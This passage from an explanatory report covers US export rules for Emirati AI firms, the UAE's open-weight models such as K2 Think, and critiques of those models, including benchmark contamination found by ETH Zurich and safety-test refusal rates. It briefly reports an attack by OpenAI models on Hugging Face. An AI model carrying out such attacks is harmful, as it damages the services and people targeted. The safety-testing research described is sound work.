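| G42 or Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | BIS approved both by name |
| A Microsoft subsidiary in the UAE | Yes, with no end date | BIS approved Microsoft and its subsidiaries |
| MGX | No | BIS only "intends to favorably review" licence applications |
| MBZUAI | Probably not | BIS does not name it, and it may be a grantee |
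| TII | Unclear | BIS does not name it, but it may count as a government agency |

Microsoft's subsidiary can receive other sensitive goods besides chips, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres, under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. G42 and Core42 cannot use that exception.

The rule is ambiguous about what happens to G42 in April. BIS says in the introduction that G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. But a note in the list of approved entities ends their authorisation on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 would therefore apparently need such a notice to keep its authorisation even if it became a U.S. company.

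Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that BIS also doesn't define what becoming a US company means. It could mean incorporating in the US, having headquarters there or having an American majority owner. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS calls the approved American firms "U.S.-headquartered" and identifies Chinese firms by where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If BIS applied a headquarters test to G42, selling a majority of the shares might not be enough to make it a US company.

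MGX's advantage is limited because BIS mentions it only in the introduction, not in the regulation itself. Each sale therefore still needs its own review, as Morgan Lewis explains.

It is less clear whether the approval covers MBZUAI, which makes K2, or TII, which makes Falcon. BIS approves "government agencies of the UAE" but excludes state-owned corporations and those agencies' contractors and grantees. MBZUAI is a university, and it is probably excluded if Abu Dhabi pays for its work through grants. TII has a better case because it is the research arm of a government council, but the council's status may not extend to TII. Both institutions also belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, and BIS does not say whether agencies "of the UAE" include those of individual emirates.

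This matters most for MBZUAI, which was Cerebras's largest customer in 2025 and wanted machines on its own premises. An exporter that misjudged the university's status could break US law, so a cautious exporter would get a licence or ask BIS first. G42 could not just buy servers and hand them over to the university, because that transfer would need a licence too. MBZUAI could still rent time on G42's computers, although a tenant that took over a whole cluster might count as an end user.

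Either institution can ask to become an approved entity. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS will judge commercial applicants case by case, weighing national security, foreign policy and their record of compliance.

### Objections to the deal

Critics mainly fear that China will get the chips or the use of them. BIS responds in the rule that it has an export control officer in the UAE working with local authorities, and that approved buyers remain subject to its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and said the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise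 UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

These answers are more convincing for smuggling than for remote use. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Abu Dhabi without moving any chips. BIS addressed this in Microsoft's 2024 licence by forbidding the training of models for people from China. Approved entities that need no licence are not bound by such conditions, and the July rule does not add an equivalent ban for them. For chips that G42 now buys, the main protections are its own monitoring, its agreement with Microsoft and BIS's general restrictions. The April deadline also gives G42 a strong incentive to behave well, at least until it passes.

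Supporters argue that refusing to supply the chips is also risky. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports the view that America's lead in chips could draw the UAE and other uncommitted countries to its side. G42's break with Huawei is good evidence that this lead influences the choice of suppliers, since Xiao said the break was necessary to work with American partners. The fate of the 42X fund suggests that it has less influence on investments.

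Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the favourable treatment of MGX. The company had used USD1, a stablecoin (a digital currency meant to hold a steady value), to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty Financial, which has ties to President Trump's family, issues USD1. Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks, according to a CNBC report reposted as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

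At the February hearing, Democrats had raised a related deal, in which a company linked to Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial shortly before Trump returned to office and months before the chip approvals. Helberg rejected any suggestion of a trade, saying the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW noted that there had been no finding of improper conduct. The Commerce Department justifies the rule by citing defence ties and the UAE's export controls, which explains better treatment for the country but not for MGX. BIS devotes one sentence to the company and gives no reason for favouring it. This does not prove that the stablecoin deal influenced the decision, but Warren's question remains unanswered.

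### Could G42 become an American company?

Days after the rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks with potential investors about raising billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

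Bloomberg also reported that month that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW, the report relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. The options included an American majority shareholder or a new entity in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions. No public report of a completed sale had emerged by early December 2026, four months before the deadline.

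Selling a majority of G42 would be a much bigger step than taking American money. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, but BIS still gave the company only a temporary approval. A majority sale would also put Inception, and with it G42's part in Jais, under American owners. A new American entity that held only the data centres might avoid that, if BIS accepted it as a US company.

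## Why does the UAE give models away, and what do critics dispute?

Abu Dhabi pays for chips that it can import only with American consent, then lets anyone download many of the models trained on them for free. The developers say that releasing the models helps science, raises the country's standing, improves AI in Arabic and gives users an alternative to American and Chinese models. Critics have disputed the test scores of K2 Think, the reasoning model that IFM and G42 released in 2025. Critics have also raised broader objections about security, surveillance and political influence.

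### The developers' reasons

Eric Xing's case for releasing models openly is mainly scientific. At the launch of K2 Think, he spoke of "cost-effective, reproducible and accountable AI" (MBZUAI, 2025). The technical report *K2-V2* notes that reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that leads a model to correct answers, helps some base models much more than others. IFM suspects that differences in the base models' training data are the cause, and outsiders can check this only if they can see the data. The data is also useful in practice, because a company that trains the model further on its own documents can mix in some of the original text so that the model keeps its earlier skills.

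This argument supports K2 much better than Jais or Falcon, whose developers withhold most of their training data.

The university's chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, placed more emphasis on national standing. He presented K2 Think as an example of systems "developed by our institutions and shared with the world". According to the launch announcement, open innovation could also help make Abu Dhabi a global leader in AI.

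Recruitment is probably another motive, although the announcement does not mention it. MBZUAI is a young university competing with rich American laboratories for researchers, many of whom want to publish their work. Commercial diplomacy may also be a motive. MBZUAI's open models include Nanda for Hindi and Sherkala for Kazakh, and a free Hindi model could help G42 in India, where it has agreed to run a supercomputer. Both motives are inferences that the developers have not confirmed.

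Jais was built mainly to widen access in Arabic, which is now also one of the aims of K2. For K2-V2, IFM extended the Jais web data to 203 billion words of Arabic, but that is only about 3% of the words it collected for the model's main training.

MBZUAI made the geopolitical case in a December 2025 blog post, *K2-V2*, which argued that almost all the leading open-weight models now came from China, and that developers could not audit or fully trust them without knowing how they were made. The post called K2 "the only high-performance open model in the West", although K2 comes from Abu Dhabi. A month later, MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) acknowledged that Olmo 3, from the American non-profit Ai2, tied with K2 for first place on Artificial Analysis's Openness Index.

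### G42 and the Open Secure AI Alliance

G42 joined the wider campaign for open models on 27 July 2026, when Nvidia launched its Open Secure AI Alliance. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the most advanced open models were essential alongside closed ones, with "security, trust and sovereign control designed in from the start", as The National (2026) reported.

The alliance followed an industry letter supporting open-weight models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic had not signed.

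Nvidia's main example was a recent attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* explains that closed AI tools blocked some of Hugging Face's investigation because they could not tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions. The case is a good argument for weights that defenders can run privately, but it does not show that defenders also need the training data. It therefore supports releases like Jais and Falcon as much as K2.

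Nvidia concedes that people can misuse open models or weaken their safeguards, but opposes blanket restrictions because closed systems carry risks too. It also has a commercial interest in open models, since it sells the chips that many of them run on.

Nvidia's list of more than 100 founding partners includes G42 but neither MBZUAI nor TII. The founding statement does not commit G42 to publishing more about Jais. Membership probably has some diplomatic value, because it puts G42 alongside Microsoft, Cisco and other American companies in the month BIS gave G42 temporary approval to receive chips.

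### How sovereign is K2 Think?

The first K2 Think was only partly built in the UAE. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) say they started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They chose it partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so they could more easily measure what their own methods added. They first trained it on worked solutions from an existing public dataset, then used reinforcement learning on about 92,000 problems with checkable answers.

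MBZUAI's launch announcement described K2 Think as "fully open source", including its training data, and did not mention Alibaba or Qwen. This claim was true only of the tuning, because Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's original training data. MBZUAI in effect corrected the claim in January 2026, when its press release for K2 Think V2, issued with G42 and Cerebras, called the new model the first version "to be open from end-to-end" (MBZUAI (2026)).

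K2 Think V2 has 70 billion parameters and is built on IFM's own K2-V2. MBZUAI calls it "fully sovereign" and says it used "only IFM-curated data". V2 is sovereign in the sense that it does not rely on another country's base model, as the first version did.

However, IFM did not create all the data it "curated". Some of V2's science questions came from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset. For K2-V2's main training, IFM used a model from the French company Mistral to write questions and answers about web pages. The pages and the added text together come to about 950 billion words. Using other people's data is normal in AI research, but it makes "fully" an exaggeration.

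Hardware is a bigger limit. The first K2 Think's advertised speed of about 2,000 tokens per second depended on Cerebras processors, and Cheng and colleagues estimate that it usually runs at about 200 on an ordinary cloud service. The United States cannot recall K2 Think V2 or easily stop MBZUAI from running it on machines the university already owns, but it could delay the chips for a successor, especially since MBZUAI is probably not an approved entity.

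Performance did not fall much when MBZUAI switched its K2 Think model from Qwen to its own base model, K2-V2. IFM's *K2 Think V2* reports 90.4% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 81.2% for the first version. The score on graduate-level science questions rose only from 71.1% to 73.0%, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 10.0% to 9.5%. The second version has more than twice as many parameters as the first, so the gains do not show that K2-V2 is a better base than Qwen for its size.

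### The ETH Zurich critique

Soon after the first K2 Think came out, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*, which disputed MBZUAI's claim that a 32-billion-parameter model could match or beat much larger ones in mathematics.

The ETH researchers' most serious finding was that K2 Think's training data contained some of the test questions. A model can score well on such questions by memorising the answers. The researchers compared the texts and found at least 87 of the 173 questions from Omni-MATH-HARD, the largest of the four mathematics tests, and about 22% of the questions from LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

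They also objected to how MBZUAI had compared K2 Think with its rivals. The published scores are for a system of several models working together:

1. An external model writes a plan for solving the problem.
2. K2 Think produces three answers.
3. An external model compares the answers in pairs and keeps the best.

The rival models answered without this help. The ETH researchers added that MBZUAI had run OpenAI's GPT-OSS models at medium reasoning effort, although a higher setting was available. They concluded that K2 Think was no better than other models of similar size.

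MBZUAI's own figures support much of this. Cheng and colleagues report K2 Think's scores without the external help, and separate scores for each test. The table shows two averages calculated from these scores, weighted by the number of questions in each test.

| | All four mathematics tests (263 questions) | Without Omni-MATH-HARD (90 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with external help | 68.0% | 81.9% |
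| K2 Think alone | 63.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4% | 86.0% |
| Nemotron 32B | 65.8% | 79.0% |

K2 Think leads these open models only when it has external help and the average includes Omni-MATH-HARD, which supplies two-thirds of the questions. Without the help, it comes last of the four. The paper's text also misreports GPT-OSS 20B's score on LiveCodeBench as 42.2%, well below K2 Think's 64.0%, while its table gives 73.2%.

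This does not prove that memorisation produced the lead, because Omni-MATH-HARD is the hardest of the four tests and K2 Think may have been better at difficult problems. Its rivals may have trained on the same questions, but their developers have not published enough data for anyone to check. The ETH researchers could find the overlap because K2 Think's tuning data was public, which is a good argument for releasing data.

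In its blog post on K2 Think V2, MBZUAI does not mention the critique, but it says that IFM had "fully decontaminated" the new reinforcement-learning data, meaning that it had removed questions that appear in the tests. This addresses the main complaint for the new model but does not defend the old scores. MBZUAI also cites outside testing by Artificial Analysis, which found that the extra training cut the hallucination rate from 89% for K2-V2 to a still high 52% for K2 Think V2.

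### Can anyone control published weights?

A government can refuse to license exports of AI chips, and an exporter can track the chips it ships. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. A Chinese company that could not legally buy the chips used in Abu Dhabi could still download a model trained on them, and monitoring G42's data centres would not prevent this.

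The Biden administration considered the problem in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which created the first US export controls on model weights. The controls covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS left out open-weight models of any size because it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since controlling it would achieve little. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

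Those controls would not have applied to K2 even if MBZUAI had kept it closed. K2-V2, the K2 model that took the most computing, used about a twentieth of the threshold in its main training.

The danger of a release depends on what it adds to the models people can already download. K2 Horizon adds little for most uses, because GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, beats it on most tests. The security objection will become stronger if G42's new data centres let Emirati developers overtake the Chinese models and those developers still publish everything. American policy could also change. In July 2026, The National reported rumours that US regulators might try to ban certain open models.

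Supporters reply that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults. With K2, they can search the training data for dangerous material and use the checkpoints to see when an ability appeared. Inspection helps people understand a risk, but it does not let anyone withdraw the model. When Cheng and colleagues found weaknesses in K2 Think's safeguards, they said they were improving its "public facing deployment", but a fix to the website does not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

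### Safety testing

MBZUAI has published more safety results for K2 than the developers of Jais and Falcon have for their models. In most of these tests, researchers send a model harmful or manipulative requests and count how often it responds safely. The K2-V2 figures come from Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI releases K2 V2 open-source reasoning model*.

| Release | What the developers tested | Safe responses |
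|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, September 2025 | 100 cases from each of 23 datasets, in four areas | 75% on average |
| K2-V2, December 2025 | 72 adversarial tests | About 86% |
| K2 Think V2, January 2026 | Four differently defined areas | 83% to 98%, depending on the area |

The scores do not show a clear trend because the tests changed. The first K2 Think was good at refusing openly harmful requests but much weaker on computer security, responding safely to only 47% of requests for help with cyberattacks. With 100 cases per dataset, that score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. K2-V2 scored above 95% in several areas, including chemistry and biology, but remained vulnerable to new kinds of attack.

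MBZUAI reports that K2 Think V2 refused 89.5% of requests to write code that exploits security flaws. V2's weakest area was privacy and physical safety, where IFM rates the risk "Critical" in its own model card. IFM released the weights anyway, with terms that prohibit harmful use and make users responsible for what they do. It cannot easily enforce those terms against someone running a private copy.

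The original 2023 Jais paper describes safety tuning and includes tests of truthfulness and social bias. For the first Falcon models, TII measured toxic language in the RefinedWeb training data, but this does not show how a finished model responds to a dangerous request. TII does not appear to have published comparable refusal scores for Falcon-H1.

### Surveillance and political content

Concern about Emirati surveillance has a precedent involving G42. In December 2019 the New York Times, citing American officials familiar with a classified assessment, reported that the UAE's government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The Associated Press then reported that company records listed G42 as ToTok's only registered shareholder. One of the app's creators denied that it was a spying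 tool.

The ToTok case is a reason for caution about online services, but less so about downloaded models. People can run K2 on their own computers without sending anything to Abu Dhabi, while the K2 Think website and app send users' questions to a service the developers control. MBZUAI has released free apps for iPhones and Android phones, which Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI officially launches K2 Think V2 with mobile apps* presents as an alternative to paid American assistants. There is no public evidence that MBZUAI or the government has used the apps for surveillance.

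Critics can also object that useful free models improve the reputation of a government that spies on its citizens and restricts political speech. This objection is hard to dismiss because the developers present the models as national achievements. But researchers also benefit, and a student can study K2's checkpoints without endorsing the government. How much the reputational gain matters is a political judgement.

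Influence over content is easier to test. Developers choose the training text and decide which questions a model should decline, so they could make it avoid criticism of the UAE's rulers or repeat official positions. MBZUAI says it tested K2 Think V2 on "region and culture specific aspects", but its published summary gives no separate score for them. Developers could use such tests to prevent real offence or to train a model to avoid legitimate political questions.

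No published study appears to have measured whether Jais, Falcon or K2 treats Emirati politics differently from comparable models, so the suspicion is neither confirmed nor ruled out. Researchers could ask each model matched questions in Arabic and English about the UAE and other governments, then compare how often it refuses or omits criticism. With K2-V2, they could also run the same questions on the base model and the tuned version. If only the tuned version avoided criticism of the UAE, they could search the published tuning data for the cause.
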